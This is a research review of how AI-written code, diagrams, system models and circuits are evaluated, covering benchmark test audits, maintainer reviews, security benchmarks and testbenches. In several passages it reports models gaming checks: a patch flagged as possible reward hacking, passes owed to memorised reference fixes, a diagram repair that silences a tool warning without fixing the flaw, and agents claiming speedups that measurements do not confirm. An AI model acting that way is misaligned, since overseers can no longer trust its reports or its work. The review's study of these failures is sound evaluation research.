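The researchers conclude that language models have largely mastered the surface-level aspects of programming and that the remaining difficulty is understanding what code should do. The sample alone can't show that, because it contains only patches that passed the original tests, which would already have removed many of the more obvious errors. It does show that most of the errors these tests missed were substantial.

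Strengthened tests can also be too strict. When the researchers inspected their new tests by hand, they found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the reference solution. They corrected these tests before reporting the 19.8%. Leaving out those 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15%, so nearly a quarter of the rejections come from tasks whose new tests needed correcting.

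Even a reasonable test may involve a judgement about intent. In a task from the web framework Django, the reference solution converts a database password to text before passing it to another program, but 25 plausible patches do not. They work for ordinary passwords but fail if someone has entered the password as a number, such as 12345 without quotation marks. Yu, Cao and colleagues count these patches as wrong. That seems fair for a widely used framework, but a reviewer who had seen only the request to change how Django passes the password might have been less sure.

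### Testing each patch against its request

The writers of a fixed set of tests have to anticipate mistakes they haven't seen. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead examines each passing attempt separately. An AI agent based on GPT-5.5 divides the request into requirements, looks for any that the attempt may violate, and writes a test for each suspected violation. The test must pass on the reference solution and fail on the attempt. A second agent then decides, from the request alone, whether it calls for the behaviour being tested.

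This procedure refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts, or 34.4%. The rate varied widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Refuted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 (18.2%) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 (53.6%) |

Four fifths of the refuted attempts come from DeepSWE, so the overall 34.4% mostly reflects that benchmark. DeepSWE contains 113 tasks written from scratch, with tests meant to avoid the weaknesses of tests inherited from pull requests. The SWE-Marathon figure comes from only two tasks.

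One SWE-Bench Pro task was to make the music server Navidrome record each album's image files. The request explicitly called for a new database column to store them. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that found the images and tried to store them in that column, but it never created the column. The only graded test checked that the program found a file called `cover.jpg` in a folder, so the patch passed. Some of Navidrome's existing tests, which the benchmark didn't run, failed with the message "no such column".

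In another attempt, the same model wrote code for Open Library, an online library catalogue. The code had to report how many users' notes it could not move because of conflicts, but it reported one failure however many conflicts there were. The benchmark's test contained exactly one conflict, so the code passed. Yao and colleagues classify this as reward hacking but do not claim to know whether the model intended it. The request mentioned recording "one failure", which a reader could have taken literally.

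Unclear requests affect the whole audit. If a requirement is only implied and most of the tested models ignore it, TestJack attributes the problem to the request and does not count it against the attempt. This is a reasonable way to avoid blaming models for failing to guess, but it could also excuse real errors. As the researchers acknowledge, models may ignore a clear requirement because their training did not reward untested behaviour. The rule is also hard to apply to SWE-bench Verified and Pro because it relies on comparing models, and the researchers ran only one there.

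Because language models both wrote the tests and judged them, TestJack's verdicts are weaker evidence than a careful reading by people who know the software. Yao and colleagues also tried a version that saved work by reusing tests written for one attempt on other attempts at the same task. It refuted 1,863 attempts across three of the benchmarks, but the full procedure reached the same verdict on only 49% of them. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to underspecified requests, the same problem that left Wang and colleagues with 51 undecided patches.

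### Tests that reject correct work

The same benchmarks also contain tests that fail correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious problems with the tests or the description in 59.4% of them:

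- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of the code that a correct solution did not need.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked functions that the description did not mention.
- Another 5.1% had other problems.

One task was to make the diagrams drawn by Pylint, a Python tool, show the types of data that a program uses. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the developers had chosen and that did not appear in the issue. A patch could produce the right diagrams and still fail because its function had a different name. In another task, the developers had fixed three issues in a single pull request. The agent was given only one of the issue descriptions, but the tests covered all three.

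OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, where unfair tests are most likely, so the 59.4% does not apply to all of SWE-bench Verified. That share is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500. The audit doesn't show how many of the other 362 tasks have similar faults.

A model can pass an unfair test if it already knows the answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks it had considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the benchmark's fixes or descriptions from memory. A model that passes may therefore have remembered the developers' solution rather than worked one out.

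OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of Pro's 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

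"Broken" here includes tests that are too strict, descriptions that are misleading or incomplete, and tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose the last of these as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by AI agents.

A model can pass a broken task. OpenAI notes that the best score on Pro had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. If 249 are broken, as the engineers counted, it must have passed at least 105. Some of those passes probably came from tests that checked too little. For others, the model may have guessed the details the tests required or memorized them from the project's public code.

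OpenAI conducted both audits and sells models that these benchmarks rank. It published specific examples that others can check, and the unnecessary function name in the Pylint task is hard to dispute. But examining tasks that models fail is a better way to find overly strict tests than overly lenient ones. This may help explain why OpenAI found relatively few lenient tests in Pro, while Yao and colleagues refuted 29% of passing attempts on it.

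### Comparing the audits

Wu and colleagues suggest recording five things about any claim that a patch is correct: where the tests came from and whether the agent could see them, which behaviour they cover, what supplied the expected answers, whether the tests ran and reported properly, and how someone turned the results into a verdict. They applied this scheme to 33 studies but did not combine the error rates, because the studies examined different kinds of patches using different procedures. They classified the studies themselves and report no measure of how well separate readers would agree.

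The four audits of plausible patches differ on most of these points:

| Audit | Agents or models | Plausible patches | Wrong | Basis of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | Three agents, including OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 877 | About 11%, or up to 31% with the uncertain cases | All developer tests, plus people reading a sample |
| Yu, Zhu and colleagues, SWE-bench Lite | 44 agents from 2024 or earlier, many using GPT-4, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 3,400 | About 5% | New tests and a repaired log reader |
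| Yu, Cao and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | The top 30 agents at the end of 2025, including ones using Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet | 11,041 | 19.8% | Strengthened tests, some corrected by hand |
| Yao and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.6 Sol | 805 | 7.6% | Tests that AI agents wrote and judged |
| Yao and colleagues, SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | 751 | 29.2% | Tests that AI agents wrote and judged |

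Progress by newer models may partly explain the fall from 19.8% to 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, but the audits also used different standards. Yao and colleagues required each refutation to be based on something in the request, while Yu, Cao and colleagues derived their tests largely from the reference solution. When Yao and colleagues ran SWE-ABS on three other benchmarks, their procedure confirmed only about half of its rejections. Newer models may also have memorized more of the reference solutions, and a patch copied from memory would pass both sets of tests.

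The higher rates on Pro and DeepSWE are easier to interpret, because Yao and colleagues used the same procedure there as on SWE-bench Verified. Those tasks involve larger changes and have more requirements that the tests can miss. Harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. When Yu, Cao and colleagues tried their method on 150 tasks from Pro, scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

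These audits suggest that between one in thirteen and one in five plausible patches for small, fairly well described faults are demonstrably wrong, and that the share is higher for larger pieces of work. The figures cover only behaviour, and a project's maintainers may reject a correct patch for other reasons. The figures also depend on the reference solutions being right. If the developers and the agent overlooked the same requirement, both versions behave alike and a differential test does not reveal the error.

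## Do maintainers accept generated code that has passed its tests?

Maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to merge into its official code. They care whether a patch works, whether it fits the rest of the project, and whether other people can change it later. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares maintainers' decisions with the test results in SWE-bench Verified. It concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches that pass, even after adjusting for inconsistent reviewing.

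### How METR ran the study

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues, using private copies of the projects as they stood when people reported the issues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 wrote the patches. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the 31 that had failed to check whether the tests were rejecting good patches.

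Reviewers disagree, and a maintainer might reject a good patch over a matter of taste. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, without telling the maintainers where any patch came from. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes.

That figure is low for code already in use, but most of the rejected fixes were probably close to acceptable. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human fixes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

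METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the issues, the model scores 34/68, or 50%, which means it did half as well as the human developers. This adjustment doesn't change the test scores because every human fix passes the tests.

On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the issues, while the maintainers would have merged their patches for about 21%, a gap of 34.9 percentage points. Normalisation raises the acceptance rate to a little over 30% and narrows the gap to 24.2 points.

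The 68% baseline comes from only 47 human fixes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's confidence intervals leave out. A true baseline of 55% would shrink the normalised gap, but only to about 18 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, since these were public, which would have raised the baseline and exaggerated the gap.

The gap appeared in all three projects but was much larger for pytest (43.1 points) than for Sphinx (23.3) or scikit-learn (18.3). Because pytest had only one reviewer, its larger gap could reflect either a stricter project or a stricter reviewer.

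### Wrong behaviour and poor quality

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not resolve the issue or had bugs, and some broke other code. Others worked but were verbose, badly styled or did not meet the project's standards. A patch is incorrect in the narrow sense only if the fix or the code around it behaves wrongly.

METR's "roughly half" is a rejection rate, not an error rate, so it doesn't contradict the lower error rates in the audits of SWE-bench patches. Still, The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors.

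The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that failed at the core task. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed them and had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on quality. A rise in test scores can therefore reflect quite different changes in the patches.

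### What the study leaves open

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after a reviewer comments on it. Maintainers might have accepted many of the patches they rejected for quality alone if the models had been asked to follow the project's style.

The reviews also differed from ordinary ones. Projects normally use continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests the software after each change. METR could not keep this working on old versions of the code, so it told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests in the patches, which favoured the models.

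METR counted every patch that failed the benchmark's tests as one maintainers would reject. This would be unfair if the tests were too strict, and OpenAI found some in the benchmark that were. METR checked 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue. This is reassuring for these three projects, though METR did not pick the patches at random.

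It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference could be chance. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

The blog Entropic Thoughts reanalysed the same results, found that a constant merge rate predicted them better than a steady rise, and concluded that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. Five models are too few to support that conclusion. An unchanged merge rate also does not show unchanged ability, since METR saw patches go from failing outright to needing only better style.

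### A smaller study of harder tasks

METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 larger tasks from two open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours. The human changes in this line of work averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study.

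The model passed the developers' tests on 38% of its runs. METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge. Only 4 of the 15 had passed the tests, so only those four are evidence about how reviewers judge code that passes. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, a third of the time the original work took.

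One task was to write a function that extracts part of a text without splitting emoji and other characters stored in several parts. The model's function behaved the same as the human version, but it didn't use the library's existing counting function and included unnecessary checks. The rest of the change lacked proper tests and documentation. METR estimated that the repairs would take 15 minutes.

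Another task was to write a function that applies an operation to each item in a list. The model's version returned the list and skipped empty positions, while the human version did neither. The request didn't specify either behaviour, and the tests didn't check for them. METR's reviewer could not say which version was right, so the model's version passed on core functionality.

The two studies are not directly comparable. METR's staff, rather than the projects' maintainers, reviewed the code in 2025, and they counted missing tests as a fault. Both projects are large and mature, with high standards that many programs don't need to meet. For example, a script that someone will run once and delete doesn't need documentation.

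### Measurements with newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's study with models released in 2026, which do far better on the tests. The benchmarking company Vals AI lists Claude Opus 5 as passing at least 90% of SWE-bench Verified tasks at every level of difficulty. The gap between the test pass rate and the rate at which maintainers accept the code could now be much larger than in METR's study, or almost zero, and only new reviews by maintainers could show which.

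The nearest substitute for maintainers' actual merge decisions is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects. For each task, a maintainer listed what a patch would need before they would merge it. Tests check some of these conditions and a language model judges others. A patch that misses any essential condition scores zero, and other patches earn points for quality.

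Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the full set in June 2026, at 51.8%. It scored 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These are average scores rather than shares of patches that maintainers would merge, and no maintainer read the individual patches. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that a revised version also gives zero to runs that looked up solutions online.

One FrontierCode task shows how code can behave correctly and still fail. The task was to send every warning in a C++ program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For multi-line warnings, Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through it and wrote the others directly to the error output. Users see the same text either way. But if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each multi-line warning will go to the file and the rest will still go to the error output.

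No test of the program's current output could reveal this, because that output is correct. The maintainer's requirement concerns what happens when someone next changes the program. Maintainability is therefore part of the intent for a library that people will keep developing, even though a narrow definition of correctness excludes it.

Snorkel AI (2026), a data company, reports a "tasteful solve rate" on its Senior SWE-Bench. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored 34.7% in July, solving 33 tasks. Only 13 tasks were solved by all three models, while 55 were solved by at least one. The choice of model can therefore matter a good deal for a particular task, even when the overall scores are identical.

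### What a real merge establishes

Millions of agents' pull requests now reach real projects, but it is hard to judge the code by whether it was merged. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites Watanabe and colleagues, who found that projects merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than ones the same people had written themselves. It also cites Ehsani and colleagues, who read rejected pull requests and found that most had been abandoned by reviewers, had duplicated other work, or had failed the build or tests. An abandoned pull request may contain good code, and a merged one may owe its quality to people who corrected it during review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) concludes from 717 cases that merge outcomes alone are a poor measure of an agent's work.

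A merged change may not do what its description claims. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes that agents claimed would make software faster. Measurements confirmed the improvement in 18 cases, but 9 changes brought no significant improvement or made performance worse. Ordinary tests check only whether the output is correct, so they can pass even if the code is no faster. In 17 of the 28 cases with tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code.

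Some faults surface after maintainers merge the code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, for example, about 15% of the agents' changes would. The difference is modest, and the changes that later needed fixing looked almost the same as the others when maintainers merged them.

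### Security as an unstated requirement

Someone who asks for a login page wants it to keep intruders out, but may not think to say so. Ordinary tests check that the right password works and a wrong one doesn't, but they rarely try what an attacker would. A security hole is wrong behaviour, unlike poor style, and it stays hidden because it appears only on inputs that no ordinary user would send.

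*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests whether generated code works and whether it is secure. It asked models to write 28 kinds of web application back end in each of 14 programming frameworks, ran functional tests on the results, and then attacked them with exploits written by security experts. OpenAI's o1 had the highest share of working programs, 60%. The attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs, and no model produced code that both worked and resisted the attacks in more than 35% of cases.

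Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built the SusVibes benchmark from 186 features that human programmers had implemented insecurely and later repaired. They removed each feature from its project and asked an agent to write it again from a description that didn't mention the weakness. They used the original functional tests to check whether the new code worked, and tests based on the later repair to check whether it was secure. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%, so nearly four in five working solutions failed the security tests.

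One task was to write the function that checks passwords in Django. Checking a password takes a noticeable amount of computation, so Django runs a dummy computation of similar length for usernames that don't exist. This prevents an attacker from using response times to tell real accounts from invented ones. Some real accounts have no usable password, and for these the agent's code returned "no" immediately. The answer was correct, but the quick response revealed that the account existed. This code passes a functional test that checks only the answer, but fails one that checks whether the dummy computation runs.

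Reminding the agent about security did little. With a general instruction to consider security, the share of secure solutions was 11.8%. It rose only to 15.1% when the researchers named the exact type of weakness to avoid. When the agent had to identify the likely weaknesses itself, the secure share was 14.5%, but the share of working solutions fell from 57.0% to 50.0%.

Newer models do better. Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, runs an extended version of SusVibes. The table combines the original result with scores from Endor Labs' *AI Code Security Benchmark* and Compagna's *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (2026).

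| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 (original study) | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 scored similarly on functional tests, but the share of working code that was also secure was about three times as high for Opus 5. Functional tests alone would not have shown most of that improvement.

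The figures for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 exclude solutions that the models appeared to have memorised from the projects' public repairs. Without this exclusion, Opus 5's secure score would be 46.4%, ahead of Fable 5.1's 41.3%. A language model makes the final decision on which solutions count as memorised, so the ranking depends partly on that model's decisions.

SusVibes deliberately uses features that human programmers got wrong, so these rates don't apply to ordinary code, much of which offers little to attack. But its security tests check for weaknesses that people had already found and fixed, so code that passes them may still have others.

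## How are generated requirements, system models and circuits judged?

Unlike programs, most requirements documents and design diagrams cannot be run, so a mistake in one may go unnoticed until someone has built a system from it. Circuit designs are easier to check because a computer can simulate a chip before it is manufactured.

### A diagram with no syntax errors

In a class diagram, each box represents a class, which is a kind of thing the system keeps records about, and lists the details recorded for it. Lines between the boxes show how the classes relate, and numbers at the ends of a line show how many members of each class can take part in the relationship.

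Suppose a library asks for a system in which members borrow copies of books, and a book may have many copies. An AI system answers with this diagram, written in PlantUML, a text notation that software turns into a picture:

```
class Member
class Book
Member "0..*" -- "0..*" Book : borrows
```

The diagram renders without error. The marking `0..*` means "any number, including none", so a member can borrow any number of books, and any number of members can borrow the same book.

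But suppose the library owns three copies of *Emma*, and Ana and Ben have each borrowed one. A system built from this diagram can record that both of them have *Emma*, but not which copy each of them has. If somebody finds a copy on a bus, the librarian can't look up who lost it. The repair is to add a class for copies:

```
class Member
class Book
class Copy
Book "1" -- "0..*" Copy : has
Member "0..1" -- "0..*" Copy : borrows
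```

Each copy now belongs to one book and is on loan to at most one member. In the terms of Lindland, Sindre and Sølvberg, the first diagram had no syntactic errors but was semantically incomplete.

The repaired diagram may also be incomplete, because it records only who has a copy now. A library that wants to know who had it last month needs another class, `Loan`, with dates. The request doesn't mention past loans, so a reviewer has to ask the librarians whether they need them, just as someone had to ask about the empty list in the largest-number program.

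### Comparing a diagram with an expert's

Researchers often judge a generated diagram by comparing it with one that an expert drew for the same request. Giannouris and Ananiadou (2025) used this method in *NOMAD* to judge a system that divides the work among several AI agents. One agent finds the classes, another finds the relationships, and others assemble the diagram. In the main experiments, all the agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

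Every diagram was syntactically correct, so the researchers' classification of errors covers only errors of meaning. Applied to the library, it looks like this:

| Part of the diagram | Error | Example in the library system |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Missing | There is no `Copy` |
| Class | Extra | There is a `Publisher` that nobody asked for |
| Class | Misrepresented | `Book` stands for a single physical volume |
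| Attribute (a recorded detail) | Missing | `Member` has no name |
| Attribute | Extra | `Book` has a price |
| Attribute | Wrong | `Copy` has a title where it needs its own number |
| Relationship | Missing | Nothing links `Book` to `Copy` |
| Relationship | Extra | A line links `Member` directly to `Book` |
| Relationship | Duplicate | Two identical lines say `borrows` |
| Relationship | Misclassified | `Copy` appears as a kind of `Book` |

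The number of errors is a poor guide to how serious they are. The faulty library diagram lacks one class and two relationships that the repaired diagram has, and it contains one extra relationship. All four errors come from a single misunderstanding. An unwanted `Publisher` class would count as only one error, and so would leaving out a member's name.

Giannouris and Ananiadou also give each diagram F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. Precision, *P*, is the share of generated elements that appear in the reference diagram. Recall, *R*, is the share of the reference diagram's elements that the system generated. F1 combines them as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The faulty library diagram has two of the three classes it needs and no wrong ones, so *P* = 1 and *R* = 2/3. Its F1 score for classes is 0.8, even though it lacks the class that lending depends on. Its score for relationships is 0.

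The researchers used eight short exercises with descriptions written by people, and a much larger case based on Northwind, a sample database from Microsoft. They compared their system with GPT-4o answering a single prompt:

| Task and method | Classes | Attributes | Relationships (strict) | Relationships (relaxed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight exercises, single prompt | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
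| Eight exercises, NOMAD | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Northwind, single prompt | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Northwind, NOMAD | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Strict scoring requires a relationship to have the right classes, direction and type. Relaxed scoring accepts any relationship between the right classes. With a single prompt, GPT-4o usually connected the right Northwind classes but often got the kind of relationship wrong.

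Scores for Northwind are mostly higher than for the exercises, even though Northwind has 212 elements and the largest exercise has 25. Giannouris and Ananiadou attribute this to the requirements. They used a script to produce Northwind's requirements from the finished database, so the text was tidy and consistent, whereas the exercises were vague in the way ordinary writing is. Most real requests are probably more like the exercises.

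Strict scoring penalises some differences that are not mistakes. One exercise said that robots can be "of type" and then listed several types. The expert drew a separate class for each type, while NOMAD drew one `Robot` class with a field for its type. One class is enough if the types differ only in name, but separate classes are better if, say, only lifting robots have a maximum load. The researchers attribute the difference to an ambiguous request, but NOMAD still loses marks for it. The scoring software also penalises synonyms. It ignores plurals and capital letters but otherwise requires the same words, so a library diagram that said `Borrower` instead of `Member` would be scored as having one class missing and one extra.

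A reference diagram can therefore be too strict, like a test that requires a particular function name. It also reflects the expert's oversights. If the expert forgot about past loans, a generated diagram would lose points for including a `Loan` class.

### Repairing what a tool can find

Some faults break general rules of good design, so software can find them without a reference diagram. In *UML Class Diagram Evaluation and Repair Strategies based on LLMs*, Liang, Liang and Wang (2026) checked generated diagrams with such a tool and also compared them with experts' diagrams. They asked GPT-4, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 to draw one diagram each for a car park, a cinema booking service and a question-and-answer site.

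The experts' diagrams contained 47 core classes, which the requirements mentioned explicitly. OpenAI's o1-preview included 44 of them, DeepSeek-R1 36 and GPT-4 28. The experts also added ten classes that the requirements did not mention but that people running the system would need, such as one for administrators. Of these ten, o1-preview included one, and the other two models included none.

This suggests that the models stayed close to the text and missed needs that experienced designers took for granted. But the evidence is thin, because eight of the ten additional classes came from the cinema project, and another expert might have left some of them out.

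The researchers then asked the models to repair their diagrams. They report average repair rates of 85% for core classes and 69% for inheritance, which is the relationship between a general class such as `Vehicle` and a special kind such as `Motorcycle`. But these figures are the average share of the experts' elements that were present after the repair, including those that had been there from the start. The counts for each case show how many of the faults the models actually fixed:

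| Fault | How the researchers found it | Result of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Broken design rule | Automatic tool | 7 of 7 fixed |
| Missing core class | Comparison with the expert's diagram | 12 of 33 fixed |
| Missing inheritance group | Comparison with the expert's diagram | 6 of 17 fixed |
| Wrong, missing or redundant relationship | Comparison with the expert's diagram | Weighted error score fell by 46% on average |

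Some of the paper's tables contradict its text, particularly on inheritance, so these counts are approximate. Still, the models fixed every problem the tool could describe precisely, but only about a third of the missing classes and inheritance groups.

Many of the remaining errors concerned composition, a relationship in which the parts belong to a whole and disappear with it. For example, DeepSeek-R1 should have used composition to link a car park to its display boards, but it drew an ordinary association. After the repair, it drew a part-whole link that still lets the boards outlast the car park. The error score fell because the new mistake was less serious.

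A repair may satisfy the tool's rule without fixing the underlying design problem. In the question-and-answer system, the tool flagged the class `Question` for having an attribute called `content` when it already inherited one with that name from the more general class `Item`. GPT-4 renamed the attributes `questionContent` and `itemContent`, and the warning disappeared. But `Question` still inherits `itemContent`, so it has two places to store a question's text, and the names don't make clear which one a programmer should use.

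This reliance on people is typical of the field. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams* (Rahmanian, Sami and Yu, 2026) reviewed 64 peer-reviewed studies from 2023 to 2025. Many studies checked whether a diagram parsed, which software can do, but most relied on expert judgement for semantic correctness. It also found many small datasets and single runs, and inconsistent reporting of how well the experts agreed. Agreement matters because experts often differ. In METR's study of code, maintainers accepted only 68% of human fixes that their own projects had already merged. Without a similar baseline for diagrams, a low score could reflect either a poor diagram or a strict expert.

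### Requirements and system models that compile

Engineers who design vehicles, aircraft and other complex products use SysML, a modelling language that covers physical parts as well as software. Its second version, SysML v2, has a text notation that a compiler can check. A SysML v2 model can also contain the requirements, written as ordinary sentences inside a formal structure.

In *SysTemp*, Bouamra, Poisson and colleagues (2025) built a system that turns a plain description of a product into such a model. Its example for a bicycle fork includes the requirement "The bike fork should be made of aluminum." An AI agent writes the model, a parser checks its grammar, and the agent corrects the errors the parser reports.

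The researchers tested the agent on five descriptions of bicycles and bicycle parts. Four of the five models ended up free of syntax errors when the agent started from an automatically generated skeleton, compared with only one without it. The researchers checked only for syntax errors and left the meaning of the models to later work. If the agent had written "steel" instead of "aluminum", the parser would still have accepted the model.

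Software can detect some errors of meaning without knowing what the customer wanted, because they would be errors in any design. *Automated Semantic Fault Localization in INCOSE SysML v2* (Al-Shami, Vepsäläinen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that declares an object's total mass to be a force. The model compiles because both are valid types, but no physical object fits it.

To train AI models to repair such faults, the researchers used a program to alter 256 valid SysML v2 files so that they broke physical rules, and kept 1,402 faulty versions that still compiled. About 93% of these contained a connection between incompatible parts, such as a mechanical drive joined to an electrical socket. The researchers trained two small language models on some of the examples and tested them on others. The models repaired fewer than 3% of the faults before training and more than 91%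 after. Without training, adding the relevant physical rules to the prompt made little difference.

The rise is impressive, but its size depends partly on how repairs were graded. A repair counted only if it matched the original file exactly, so a different repair that also obeyed the rules would have failed. Training may have taught the models which answer was expected as well as how to find faults. The same program created the faults for training and testing, and Al-Shami and colleagues acknowledge that engineers may make other kinds of mistakes.

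Physical rules also catch only some errors. Suppose a model of an electric car calculates its total mass from the body, motor and wheels but leaves out the battery. The total has the right type and units, and every connection may be valid. Only someone who knows what belongs in the car would notice the omission.

### Testing a circuit in simulation

Chip designers describe circuits in languages such as Verilog, and a simulator can compute what the circuit would do. This makes a circuit more like a program than a diagram. Most circuits have a clock, which ticks at regular intervals, and a state, which is what the circuit stores from one tick to the next.

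A testbench is software that tests a circuit in simulation. It works as follows:

1. It resets the circuit to a known state.
2. It supplies an input and advances the clock by one tick.
3. It reads the output and compares it with the expected output.
4. It repeats the second and third steps for the rest of the inputs, and reports any difference.

Tan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoVeriFix*, illustrate this with a small circuit that has four states. It receives a 0 or a 1 at each tick and moves between states according to this table:

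| State | Next state if the input is 0 | Next state if the input is 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (after a reset) | A | B | 0 |
| B | C | B | 0 |
| C | A | D | 0 |
| D | C | B | 1 |

The circuit outputs 1 whenever the last three inputs were 1, 0, 1. A language model first proposed the test inputs 1, 1, 0. These take the circuit from state A to B, keep it in B, and then move it to C. The circuit never reaches D, so the expected output is always 0, and a broken circuit that always outputs 0 would pass the test.

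Tan and colleagues address this by measuring how much of the design the test inputs exercise. They have a language model write a Python program that behaves as the circuit should, and use its outputs as the expected answers. If the inputs execute less than 85% of the program's lines, the model receives a list of the missed lines and writes new inputs. In the example, it produced 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, which reaches D and exposes the circuit that always outputs 0.

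But those seven inputs never give the circuit a 1 while it is in state D. A faulty circuit that goes from D to A on a 1, instead of to B, would pass all seven tests. On the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, it would detect the first 1, 0, 1 and miss the second. Two of the eight transitions in the table remain untested, but they take up only about 2 of the Python program's roughly 30 lines, so coverage is already above the 85% target.

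The researchers measured how often designs that passed a generated testbench were wrong, using two standard collections of circuit problems to judge correctness. With the first set of test inputs, 22% to 29% of the passing designs were wrong for GPT-4 and about 30% for GPT-3.5. After the model extended the inputs, the share fell below 9% for GPT-4 and below 12% for GPT-3.5. Every design that the generated testbenches rejected was wrong.

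Both models are several generations old, and newer ones may write better circuits and tests. The figures may also be too low, because they include only the wrong designs that the final evaluation exposed.

### Proving that two circuits are equivalent

If a trusted version of the circuit already exists, an equivalence check can do much more than a testbench. Instead of trying selected inputs, it attempts to prove that two circuits always give the same outputs. Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues (2025), in *NotSoTiny*, carry it out in these steps:

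1. Software loads the reference circuit and the generated circuit and converts them to the same internal form.
2. It joins them into one larger circuit, called a miter, which sends the same inputs to both and compares their outputs bit by bit. A single signal shows whether all the bits agree.
3. A program called a SAT solver, which searches for values that satisfy a logical formula, looks for any input that makes the outputs differ. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample that a designer can examine. If it proves that there is none, the circuits are equivalent for every input.
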